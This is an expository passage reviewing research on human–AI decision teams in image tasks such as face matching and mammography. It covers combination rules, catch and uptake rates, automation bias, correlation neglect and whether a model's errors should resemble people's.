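Face matching allows an even simpler rule, because people and programs can both rate how likely two photographs are to show the same person. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, converted a network's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings, then averaged the human and network scores for each pair of faces. Their 73 participants, from students to forensic face examiners, had rated 84 pairs on a five-point scale.

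Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. The network's AUC was 0.947. Averaging a person's ratings with the network's helped most when the two were about equally accurate, and it still helped when the person's AUC was up to 0.092 below the network's. For most people further below, the average was less accurate than the network alone.

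Phillips and colleagues then used the average only for people whose AUC was within 0.092 of the network's, and used the network's score alone for the rest. The mean AUC was 0.969. Averaging everyone with the network gave a similar mean, but weak participants made some results far lower. The researchers chose the 0.092 limit using the same answers they used to test the rule, so another group of people might gain less from it. In a second face test, people could be even further below the network and still improve the combined result.

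The limit applies to a plain average, which gives both partners equal weight. According to the theory in the previous section, giving less accurate people a well-chosen smaller weight would let many of them contribute too. Choosing that weight would require earlier tests of both partners.

Face experts and networks can be similarly accurate and still judge faces differently. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* tested four networks from 2015 to 2017. All were within the range of human accuracy, and the newest scored above the median forensic examiner. Averaging several examiners' ratings was substantially more accurate than relying on one examiner.

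Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared ten networks with forensic examiners and super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability to identify faces. On 20 difficult pairs of faces, examiners had an average AUC of 0.91, while super-recognisers and networks both averaged 0.88. The human experts and networks disagreed about which faces were similar, and the researchers found that statistically fusing different experts' scores was the most promising way to use their diversity.

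The human groups also used the rating scale differently. Many of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same person, and the examiners never made errors of this kind. A plain average gives these errors great weight. Adjusting each person's ratings to their past accuracy before averaging would reduce the errors' influence.

### Results with newer vision models

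Most of these image results come from networks that date from the 2010s. A search found no reruns on ImageNet-16H with vision models from 2025 or 2026. Nalisnick and colleagues still used VGG-19 in 2026. *PLACO* (2026), a method for choosing which people to consult, used a network with 43.4% accuracy on the dataset and simulated the people's answers.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested a vision transformer alongside older networks. For every model, the model and the human decisions each contained useful information that the other lacked. But the paper measures the information an ideal rule could use, and a simple rule may capture much less.

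Combining answers may gain less with a current model, which could be far more accurate than the person or make more of the same errors. The model may also answer in words without giving a probability for every category. Li and Steyvers mention two other ways to estimate its confidence: asking the same question repeatedly to see how often the answer changes, or using the probabilities the model gives to the words in its answer. Either can be used for routing if it separates right answers from wrong ones on the team's own images.

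## When a person decides with the model's answer in view

When a person sees the model's answer before making the final decision, the team's accuracy depends on how well that person can tell good advice from bad.

Two rates describe what the person does with the model's answer. The catch rate (r) is how often the person's final answer is still right on images that the person would get right alone but the model gets wrong. The uptake rate (s) is how often the person's final answer becomes right on images that the person would get wrong alone but the model gets right.

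### The break-even point

In the running example, only the person is right on 91 images and only the model is right on 141. If the person keeps the 709 answers that both partners have right, and the 59 shared errors stay wrong, the number of right answers is

709 + 91r + 141s.

The model alone gets 850 right, so the team beats it only if

91r > 141(1 − s).

The left side counts the model's errors that the person catches, and the right side counts the model's correct answers that the person rejects.

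If r is 0.7 and s is 0.8, the person catches 64 of the model's errors and rejects 28 of its right answers, so the team gets 886 images right, compared with 850 for the model alone. If r is 0.4 and s is 0.7, the person catches 36 errors but rejects 42 right answers, and the team gets 844. That is 44 more than the person gets alone but 6 fewer than the model does. A reviewer in this position would notice the model's help but miss the small loss in accuracy from their own decisions.

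A person who can't tell the model's errors from its right answers defers to it equally often whether it is right or wrong, so r = 1 − s. In this example, such a person is never more accurate than the model, however often they defer, because the model is right more often than they are when the two disagree.

The team needs a higher catch rate when the person's and the model's errors overlap more. If κ were 0.6 instead of 0.2, there would be 33 images that only the person got right and 83 that only the model got right.

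| Uptake rate | Catch rate needed to match the model, κ = 0.2 | Catch rate needed to match the model, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 25% |
| 80% | 31% | 50% |
| 70% | 46% | 75% |
| 60% | 62% | Impossible |
| 50% | 77% | Impossible |

### How the model's errors go unnoticed

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. With images, the displayed answer may also affect how carefully people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report, describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the AI wrongly marked a cancer case as clear, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some may never have looked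 closely enough to see that the AI was wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough against one's own evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it by showing 27 radiologists suggested ratings that were presented as an AI's. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the results. The suggested rating was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

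These percentages limit what the catch rate could have been, but they are not catch rates themselves, because the radiologists would have got some of the 12 cases wrong without any suggestion. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of those cases correctly unaided, their catch rate was at most 0.198 / 0.60, or 33%. At that catch rate, the team in the running example would need an uptake rate above 79% to beat the model.

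The effect may not be specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate however it was labelled. Hiding that an answer comes from a model may therefore do little to protect the person's judgement.

Rare errors make checking seem less worthwhile. In the running example, a person who checks everything comes across an error they could correct about once in 11 images. With a better model that made only five such errors in 1,000 images, they would check 200 images for each one. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes overreliance as often being a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefit. That trade-off can suit a busy reviewer but be bad for the organisation if a single missed error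 does serious harm. Rare errors also give people little chance to learn what the model's errors look like. Rarity doesn't explain the mammography result, though, because 30% of those suggestions were wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who weigh the model's answer carefully can also go wrong if they treat it as independent evidence when it isn't. Economists call this correlation neglect.

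Suppose cancer and no cancer are equally likely before a doctor sees any evidence. The doctor then sees a shadow on a scan that favours cancer 4 to 1 and a patient record that favours no cancer 6 to 1. The combined odds of cancer are 4 to 6, so the doctor correctly decides against it. A model that sees only the scan now reports odds of 4 to 1 for cancer. Its report is based on the same shadow, so it should not change the doctor's odds. A doctor who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, gets 16 to 6 in favour of cancer, and switches to the wrong diagnosis.

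*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this makes advice harmful. It treats the evidence as a pool of separate cues, and the person and the model each have some of them. The overlap λ is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. It describes shared evidence, so it differs from both κ and the latent correlation ρ.

Their person estimates a number and neglects the overlap entirely. The expected squared error is then

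1/T + 2λτA/T², with T = τ0 + τH + τA.

Here τ0 is the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, τH is the precision of the person's evidence, and τA is the precision of the model's evidence. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The first term is the error the person would have if the two sources really were independent, and the second is the extra error caused by their overlap.

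When τ0 and τH are 1, τA is 0.4 and λ is 0.7, a person's expected error without the model is 0.500. With the model, it rises to 0.514 if the person ignores the overlap and falls to 0.489 if they allow for it correctly. A weak model harms a person who ignores the overlap whenever λ is above one half, meaning that they already hold more than half of the model's evidence. If the model is strong enough, its new evidence outweighs the harm from double counting.

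In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) extended their theory to yes-or-no decisions and added a weight for trust. We can convert their thresholds into accuracies. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time, neglects the overlap and gives the model's evidence full weight. If λ is 0.5, the team is more accurate than either partner alone with a model whose accuracy is anywhere between chance and about 86%. If λ is 0.9, the model's accuracy must be between about 77% and 81%. A weaker model makes the person less accurate, and a stronger one would be more accurate alone than in the team.

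If the person gives the model only half weight, the lower limit falls from 77% to 74% when λ is 0.9, because the person also counts the shared evidence less. But when λ is 0.5, the upper limit falls from 86% to 84%. Distrusting the model somewhat therefore protects a person better against a weak, redundant model but reduces what they gain from a good one.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such mistakes in an experiment with professional radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, but seeing contextual information that the AI lacked did. The researchers found that, when revising their beliefs, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated the predictions as independent of their own information.

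Kong and colleagues got a different result on text. They analysed answers from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers didn't ignore overlap completely, but the data couldn't show how much of it they recognised. Overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, so double counting could have done little harm. Double counting may matter more with images, where the partners look at the same picture. Amin and colleagues' example of highly redundant advice is an AI that reads the same X-ray as the expert.

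### Rejecting good advice

Giving the model too little weight lowers the uptake rate. Kong and colleagues studied ChatBench workers who first answered alone and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer. The researchers estimate that the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The workers' accuracy still rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

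With GPT-4o, the team was right 85.1% of the time and the model alone 88.4%. The workers chose GPT-4o's answer in about 70% of disagreements. The researchers simulated a rule that compared each worker's stated confidence with GPT-4o's record on the same question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still below the model's own. With Llama, the team was right 79.5% of the time and the model alone 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

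Professionals show the same reluctance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a re-analysis of the radiologists' data and a new experiment. In both, people kept giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate.

One person can both reject good advice and accept bad advice, so this need not contradict the evidence of automation bias. Somebody who usually keeps their own answer will turn down much good advice, but may still switch to the model's answer when unsure, including on images where their first answer was right. Both r and s are then too low. Raising trust in general would improve one rate and lower the other, so a team needs to know both before it trains people to rely on the model more or less.

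People also lose trust in a model after seeing it fail. In a 2022 user study by Papenmeier and colleagues, cited in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025), people's estimate of a model's accuracy fell more after it had failed on a simple task than after it had failed on a hard one. But failure on an easy task isn't a safe guide to an image classifier's accuracy, because a classifier can fail on a picture that looks obvious to people and still be right on most pictures that people find hard.

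This is a problem for a team that wants error diversity, because the model's errors on easy images are the ones a person is most likely to catch, and each one may make the person less willing to take its advice on difficult images. In the running example, suppose that a series of obvious mistakes makes the reviewer more sceptical, so that the catch rate rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and the uptake rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The reviewer now catches 18 more errors but rejects 28 more right answers, and the team's total falls from 886 correct answers to 876.

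### Noisy photographs with three assistants

People sometimes use a model's advice well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers recruited 132 people online to sort 256 noisy photographs into 16 everyday categories. They trained three versions of the VGG-19 network for different lengths of time. Assistant A was less accurate than people, B was about as accurate and C was more accurate. Each participant worked with one assistant.

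The assistant's answer appeared beside the photograph, with more probable categories shaded a darker green. Participants chose a category and marked their confidence as low, medium or high. After every image, they saw the correct answer. Blocks of 48 images with the assistant alternated with blocks of 16 without it, so the researchers could compare the same people in both conditions.

People became more accurate with all three assistants, including the one that was less accurate than they were. The researchers describe the participants as close to the ceiling and conclude that there was no automation bias.

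The strongest evidence comes from assistant A. Participants who worked with it did better than the assistant itself, so they can't simply have accepted its answers. With B and C, the team's accuracy was closer to the model's own. If the team was also close to the ceiling, the model must have been too, and these conditions were an easier test of whether people catch errors.

The check for automation bias was also lenient. The researchers compared participants' accuracy with what they would have scored by always accepting the assistant's answer, so a person who accepted most of its errors but not all would still differ from that benchmark. Participants gave no answer of their own before seeing the assistant's, so the experiment can't show how often they abandoned a correct first answer.

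Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three reasons for the good result: people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure, rating their confidence made them think about the decision, and feedback taught them how reliable the assistant was. The experiment varied none of these, so it doesn't show which mattered. Radiologists usually lack such feedback, because the truth about a scan may take months to emerge.

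### Face pairs that people judged unaided

Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues compared people with two face-recognition networks on pairs of photographs. The networks judged 5,460 pairs. At least one network was wrong on 363 pairs, with 126 false matches (different people judged to be the same) and 237 missed matches. Both were wrong on 137. These counts imply a κ of 0.53 between the networks.

The researchers showed people all 363 pairs, plus 180 that both networks had judged correctly, and averaged three people's ratings for each pair. People were wrong on only 6 of the 126 false matches. They had more trouble with missed matches, especially those that both networks had missed. Disagreement between two models may therefore be a better reason to ask a person than low confidence alone, because the person is more likely to know the answer.

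The participants never saw the networks' answers, so this experiment measured how many errors people could correct when they judged each pair independently. The eye-tracking and mammography results give good reason to expect that their success rate on false matches would have been lower than 95% if the screen had already shown "match".

The two networks together were 93.5% accurate. In the researchers' simulation, having people review the 10% of pairs on which the networks disagreed or were least confident raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Reviewing the same number of pairs, chosen without regard to disagreement or confidence, added only 0.4 points.

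Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues also expect people to reject a face-matching system more readily if its threshold is set to avoid missed matches. That setting produces more false matches, which people rarely make themselves and easily recognise as mistakes. The researchers didn't test this prediction, but it is consistent with people losing trust in a model after it fails on easy cases.

### The average result

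Across many experiments, people advised by a model do worse than the better of the two would alone. The table gives Hedges' g, the difference from the better partner in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. The first five rows come from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments and 370 effects. The last row comes from their update, which covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*).

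| Experiments | Difference from the better partner |
|---|---|
| All, 2024 review | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating content | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| Generative AI, 2026 update | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

For the update, AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers made small checks. The comparison with the better partner uses 171 effects from 54 experiments, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The problem persists with newer models.

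Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. Whether the person or the AI is better alone matters far more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* quotes Malone making the same point.

But the pattern could arise even if people used advice the same way in both situations. Suppose a person usually keeps their own answer, with a catch rate of 0.8 and an uptake rate of 0.4. In the running example, where the model is better, the team gets 709 + 73 + 56 = 838 images right, fewer than the model's 850. If the accuracies were swapped, so that the person was right on 850 images and the model on 800, the same two rates would give 709 + 113 + 36 = 858, which beats both partners. Reluctance to take advice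 does little harm when the person is usually the one who is right. Giving the AI too little weight, as the radiologists and the ChatBench workers both did, would therefore produce gains with a weaker AI and losses with a stronger one.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object that the experiments in the 2024 review gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the review. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

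Human-AI teams did better relative to the better partner in studies with feedback (+0.12) than in studies without it (−0.17), but the interval for the difference just includes zero. No study varied feedback within a single experiment, so the difference may have other causes. The result agrees with the noisy-photograph study, where people saw the right answer after every image.

### Why fixed rules can gain when advised people don't

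Fixed rules for combining a person's answer with a model's have produced gains on the kinds of image where many advised people would be expected to struggle. This is partly because the person answers before seeing the model's answer. If the person is right and the model is wrong, the rule can still use the right answer. A person who sees the model's answer may abandon the right one, or may never look closely enough to find it.

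A rule can also be fitted to images with known labels, so that it corrects consistently for a person's tendency to confuse cats with dogs, or for overlap between the two partners' evidence. An advised person has to estimate these things from memory, usually without feedback, and correct for them consistently through a long session. Agarwal and colleagues found that professionals made errors in this step.

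The two bodies of evidence also cover different tasks. Many tests of fixed rules used noisy photographs, on which people and networks had similar accuracy. The review covers many kinds of decision, including some in which the AI was far better. Rules have also had limited success on text. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with a language model's (0.41) than two language models' errors did with each other (0.60), yet the study's routing rules produced no consistent gain. The errors differed enough for a gain to be possible, but the available signals didn't show which answer to trust.

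A person who sees the model's answer can use information that a rule doesn't have. Kong and colleagues' simulated rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers when applied to Llama's answers. The rule used only the worker's confidence and Llama's average accuracy on the question, while the workers could read Llama's response and judge its reasoning. A vision model that returns only a label gives people much less to judge, so a fixed rule seems safer for such a model if the team has enough labelled images to set it up.

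### Recording the person's answer first

In an answer-first procedure, the person gives an answer before seeing the model's answer, and may then revise it. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research finding that requiring an initial decision can reduce overreliance. The person has to look at the whole image before seeing the model's answer, so a wrong suggestion cannot end that search early.

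The procedure may also make people defend their first answers, which would lower the uptake rate. The ChatBench workers whom Kong and colleagues studied had all answered first, and they gave the AI too little weight. The analysis didn't compare them with workers who could use the AI straight away, so it doesn't show that the procedure caused this. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues make the practical objection that asking for a full unaided answer on every image requires much of the labour that the assistant was meant to save.

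Its clearest advantage is that it lets a team measure both rates:

1. Choose images with known labels and record the person's answer to each before showing the model's.
2. Show the model's answer and record the final one.
3. Among images where the first answer was right and the model wrong, count how often the final answer is right. This gives r.
4. Among images where the first answer was wrong and the model right, count how often the final answer is right. This gives s.
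5. Compare the team's total with the model's total on the same images.

With 1,000 images in the proportions of the running example, the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points for a catch rate of 70% and about ±7 for an uptake rate of 80%. The passing team, with 886 right answers, would be clearly ahead of the model's 850, but the failing team's 844 would be too close to the model's score to tell which was better.

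People who know they will see the model's answer may be careless with their first answers. The apparent uptake rate then rises, because they correct slips they would not have made alone. A team can check for this by mixing in blocks of images that people judge without the model, as in the noisy-photograph experiment, and comparing accuracy on those blocks with the accuracy of the first answers.

The team can also apply a fixed rule to the first answers afterwards, to calculate what the rule would have scored on the same images. If the rule scores higher than the person's final answers, there is little reason to have the person revise.

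### Other remedies

There is only weak evidence for the most obvious remedy, showing the model's confidence. In the 2024 review, displaying confidence made no significant difference, and neither did explanations. *Human-AI Complementarity* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that both can make overreliance worse. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment didn't test these proposals.

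Explanations may work better when people can find out whether their decisions were right. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, studies that gave explanations without feedback had an average effect of −0.31 relative to the better partner, with an interval clearly below zero. Studies that gave both averaged +0.30, but this rests on only 24 effects and the interval includes zero. This is plausibly because an explanation makes any answer more convincing, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to trust. A team can provide feedback during training by using labelled images, even if correct answers are delayed or unavailable in daily work.

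When the person and the AI do separate parts of a task, nobody has to choose between two complete answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial loss. In the 2026 update, team performance relative to the better partner alone was significantly higher in experiments with some division of labour than in those without. The researchers treat this as a lead to follow up because the two groups of experiments may differ in other ways.

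Xu and colleagues saw a similar difference on text questions their model was unsure about. When people saw the model's top two answers, their accuracy rose on the 46 questions the model got right and hardly changed on the 76 it got wrong. People who saw a wrong answer from the model adopted it more than half the time. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. Few image tasks divide into parts so easily, but a reviewer could, for example, mark suspicious regions on a scan before a model classifies them.

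The remaining option is to stop showing the model's answer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' errors in using predictions can be corrected, the best design assigns most cases to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Based on their theory, Kong and colleagues likewise recommend withholding a weak model's answer from people who double-count it, and letting a strong enough model decide alone. Where the law requires a human decision, the model can't decide alone, but the organisation can still have the person judge the image unaided and send any disagreement with the model to a second reader.

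## Choosing between a model that errs like people and one that does not

Two equally accurate models can differ in how often they fail on the same images as people. Steyvers and colleagues favour the one that shares fewer failures with people, because they think good advice should be accurate and "as independent as possible from human judgment". They suggest producing the predictions by a different mechanism or changing the model's learning objective. They note that researchers who model natural intelligence want the opposite, since they aim to reproduce how people process information.

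The case for a model that errs like people is that it contradicts them less often and so is more likely to keep their trust. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026), people's trust depends heavily on whether a model agrees with them on images they feel confident about. If it contradicts them on those images, they trust it less even when it is right, and they may then ignore it on the images where they need help.

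Steyvers and colleagues combined the answers with a formula, so trust could not affect their results. A team that also uses a fixed rule can ignore trust and, if the two partners are about equally accurate, prefer the model whose errors overlap less with the person's. The choice is harder when the person sees the model's answer, because trust can then affect the result.

### The two models on the running example

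Suppose both models get 850 of the 1,000 images right, and the person working alone gets 800 right. One model has a κ of 0.2 with the person, and the other has a κ of 0.6. With either model, the person has a catch rate of 0.5 and an uptake rate of 0.8. The table gives the expected counts.

| | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors that the person would also make alone | 59 | 117 |
| Model errors that the person would get right alone | 91 | 33 |
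| Model errors that the person catches | 45.5 | 16.5 |
| Model errors that remain in the final answers | 104.5 | 133.5 |
| Right answers from the model that the person rejects | 28.2 | 16.6 |
| Right final answers | 867.3 | 849.9 |

The team with the low-overlap model gets about 17 more images right, while the team with the human-like model does no better than that model would alone.

Most of the difference comes from the first row. Both models make 150 errors, but the person would also make 117 of the human-like model's errors and only 59 of the low-overlap model's. Checking the model more carefully can't catch these shared errors, because the person gets those images wrong even without advice. A reviewer who caught every error they could would correct only 33 of the human-like model's errors. With the low-overlap model, a reviewer would correct as many by catching 36% of the 91 errors that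 aren't shared.

Shared errors are also hard to find afterwards. In a task with two categories, the person and the low-overlap model agree on 768 images and are wrong on 7.7% of them, while the person and the human-like model agree on 884 and are wrong on 13.2%. A team that sends only disagreements to a second reader would not review any of these errors. However, the low-overlap model creates more work because it disagrees with the person on 232 images instead of 116.

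If the uptake rate stays at 0.8, the low-overlap model keeps its lead unless its catch rate falls below about 31%, and it leaves more unnoticed errors than the human-like model only if its catch rate falls below about 18%. But the trust argument is mainly about uptake, and with the catch rate fixed at 0.5, the lead disappears if uptake of the low-overlap model's advice falls below about 68%.

An audit that counted only the right answers people give up could still favour the human-like model, because the person gives up 16.5 right answers with that model and 45.5 with the low-overlap one. That count leaves out the errors the person and the model share, where the person had no right answer to give up.

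### How much trust can change the result

For any pair of rates, the number of right final answers in this example is

800 + 50s + P(r + s − 1),

where P is the number of images that only the person gets right, either 91 or 33. The 50 is the model's lead over the person in right answers. The term r + s − 1 is how much more often the person accepts the model's answer when it is right than when it is wrong, on images where exactly one of them is right. Low overlap helps only if this term is positive. A person who accepts advice without regard to whether it is right gains nothing from a larger P, and the better model is then simply the one whose advice they accept more often.

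*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) tested this kind of trust with 901 participants and equally accurate decision aids. When an aid contradicted them, participants were more likely to follow it if its errors resembled people's. Suppose people in the running example accept opposing advice 40% of the time from the human-like model and 25% of the time from the low-overlap model, whether or not the advice is right. The team would get 820 images right with the human-like model and about 813 with the low-overlap one.

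In the experiments, the aids that were less like people still influenced people's decisions more overall, because they disagreed with people more often. Whether that extra influence helps a team depends on how well people choose which advice to follow.

Agreement can also lead people to trust a model more than its accuracy justifies. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that combined several types of input and showed what each type suggested. The combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed, yet participants followed it more when the parts agreed. The paper also cites research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after the researchers told them that only independent support should count. Neither study measured agreement between a person and a model. But if people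 react the same way to a model that agrees with them, they will be most reassured by the human-like model on the images where both are wrong.

Kong and colleagues add an argument for low overlap that accounts for human behaviour. When a person double-counts shared evidence and already has more than 1 − β/2 of the model's evidence, where β is the weight they give to the model, replacing a weak model with a somewhat stronger one makes the team less accurate. This threshold is one half at full weight and three quarters at half weight. The team avoids the loss if the improvement comes from evidence the person lacks.

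### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Counting right answers gives every error the same weight. In medical screening, a missed cancer usually does far more harm than a false alarm, and κ doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose the 1,000 images are scans and 200 of them show disease. The person alone misses 50 cases and raises 150 false alarms, while each model misses 40 cases and raises 110 false alarms. If shared errors split between misses and false alarms in the same proportion as the model's errors, the team misses about 35 cases with the low-overlap model and 39 with the high-overlap model. It raises 98 false alarms with the first and 111 with the second, so the low-overlap model is better however misses are weighed against false alarms.

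The result can reverse if the overlap is concentrated in one type of error. In the next table, the low-overlap model misses mostly the same cases as the person, while the human-like model mainly shares the person's false alarms. The totals, κ, r and s are the same as before.

| | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared misses | 30 | 10 |
| Shared false alarms | 29 | 107 |
| Team's misses | 39 | 33 |
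| Team's false alarms | 94 | 117 |
| Cost if a miss counts the same as a false alarm | 133 | 150 |
| Cost if a miss counts ten times as much | 484 | 447 |

The human-like model is the better choice once a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm, even though the team makes 17 more errors with it. These numbers are extreme, but uneven overlap does occur. In the face-matching test by Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues, people rarely made the same false matches as the networks but had more trouble with the matches the networks missed. If misses and false alarms are not equally bad, a team should therefore fill in the four cells twice, once for images that show the condition and once for those that don't. The catch rate may also differ between the two groups.

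### Training a model to do best where people do worst

A team that can train its own model can try to change the model's overlap with a person, but making the model larger may not help. In Kong and colleagues' theory, a model that grows by sampling more evidence at random from a fixed pool keeps the same expected overlap with a given person. To change the overlap, the team has to steer the model's training towards what the person lacks.

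Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, did this by training a model together with the rule that decides when to ask a person. The usual method trains the model first and then fits a deferral rule to it. Their joint method minimises

loss(y, q·h + (1 − q)·m) + c·q.

Here y is the true label, h is the person's recorded answer, m is the model's set of probabilities and c is the cost of asking. The deferral rule sets q between 0 and 1 for each image, and a higher q gives the person's answer more weight. When q is close to 1, changing the model's probabilities hardly affects the loss. Training therefore fits the model mainly to the images it will answer itself.

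In use, the system asks only when q is greater than (1 − q) times the model's highest probability. For example, if q is 0.4, it asks when the highest probability is 0.5, because 0.4 is greater than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It does not ask when the highest probability is 0.9, because 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

A second version estimates how much the person's answer would help. One network predicts the true label from the image, another predicts what the person would say, and a third predicts the true label from both the image and the person's answer. The system consults the person when the expected improvement outweighs the cost of asking. In the joint form, all three networks learn together to reduce the team's loss.

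Wilder and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, from Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort galaxies into five classes. The researchers used 10,000 examples for training and 4,000 for testing, took one volunteer's label as the human answer, and used the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. The second task was to detect the spread of breast cancer in 127 slides of lymph node tissue from CAMELYON16, a public competition. A panel of pathologists working under time pressure supplied the human answers, and an expert with unlimited time supplied the truth.

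The table shows how much joint training reduced the loss (errors plus a penalty for asking) in the second version, averaged over a range of penalties.

| Task and network | Reduction in loss | Reduction when a miss counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, one layer | 38.9% | Not tested |
| Galaxies, two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | Not tested |
| Slides, one layer | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Slides, two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 1.9% |
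| Slides, two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 1.7% |

Joint training helped small networks most. A network with little capacity can't learn everything, so it matters more which images it learns to get right. All the networks tested are tiny by current standards, and a large modern model would probably gain less, except where some errors do more harm than others. The slide task had only 127 slides, and some of the differences on it were not statistically significant.

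More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group that contained only 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group. The jointly trained model made no errors there, but it made more errors on a group where the pathologists were almost perfect, and the total loss fell by 2%. The first group contained only about 13 slides, so the improvement there amounts to roughly four slides.

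In these tests the system chose when to ask a person, and nobody had to decide whether to believe the model. Joint training pushes the model's errors towards images that people find easy. If the person saw the model's answer on every image, these mistakes would undermine their trust the most.

### Switching between an aligned and a complementary model

Amin, Yin and Khanna try to get the benefits of both kinds of model by training two and showing the person one answer at a time. They start from a simple theory in which a person keeps their own answer on images where their confidence is above a threshold. On the other images, the person accepts the model's answer with a probability equal to one minus the rate at which the model contradicts them on the confident images. For example, if the model contradicts them on 10% of the images they are confident about, they accept its answer on 90% of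 the others.

The aligned model learns to reproduce people's answers on images where they are confident. The complementary model learns the true labels, with most weight on images where people are unsure. For each new image, the system displays the more confident model's answer. The researchers call this rule the Rational Routing Shortcut because it doesn't require knowing how confident the person is.

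They prove that the shortcut's team accuracy is at most ε below that of ideal switching, in which the system always knows whether the person is confident. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each model's stated confidence is within ε of its true probability of success, which means matching the person for the aligned model and being right for the complementary one.
- The aligned model is at least as confident as the complementary one on every image where the person is confident.
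- If the aligned model is the more confident one on an image where the person is unsure, its chance of being right is at most ε lower than the complementary model's.

The second condition, that the system never shows the complementary model's answer to a confident person, assumes much of what the shortcut has to achieve. The guarantee also applies only if people behave as the theory of trust predicts. And it compares the shortcut with ideal switching, so the team may not beat the person or the models alone.

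The researchers tested the system on synthetic college admissions and on WoofNette, a set of photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. WoofNette has 9,446 training images and 4,054 test images. People had labelled 500 images in a pilot study, and the researchers used those labels to simulate human answers and confidence for the whole set. The simulated people then accepted or rejected the system's advice as the theory predicts, and no real person saw that advice.

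| Model on WoofNette | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ideal switching | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Switching by the shortcut | 82.6% | 75.1% |

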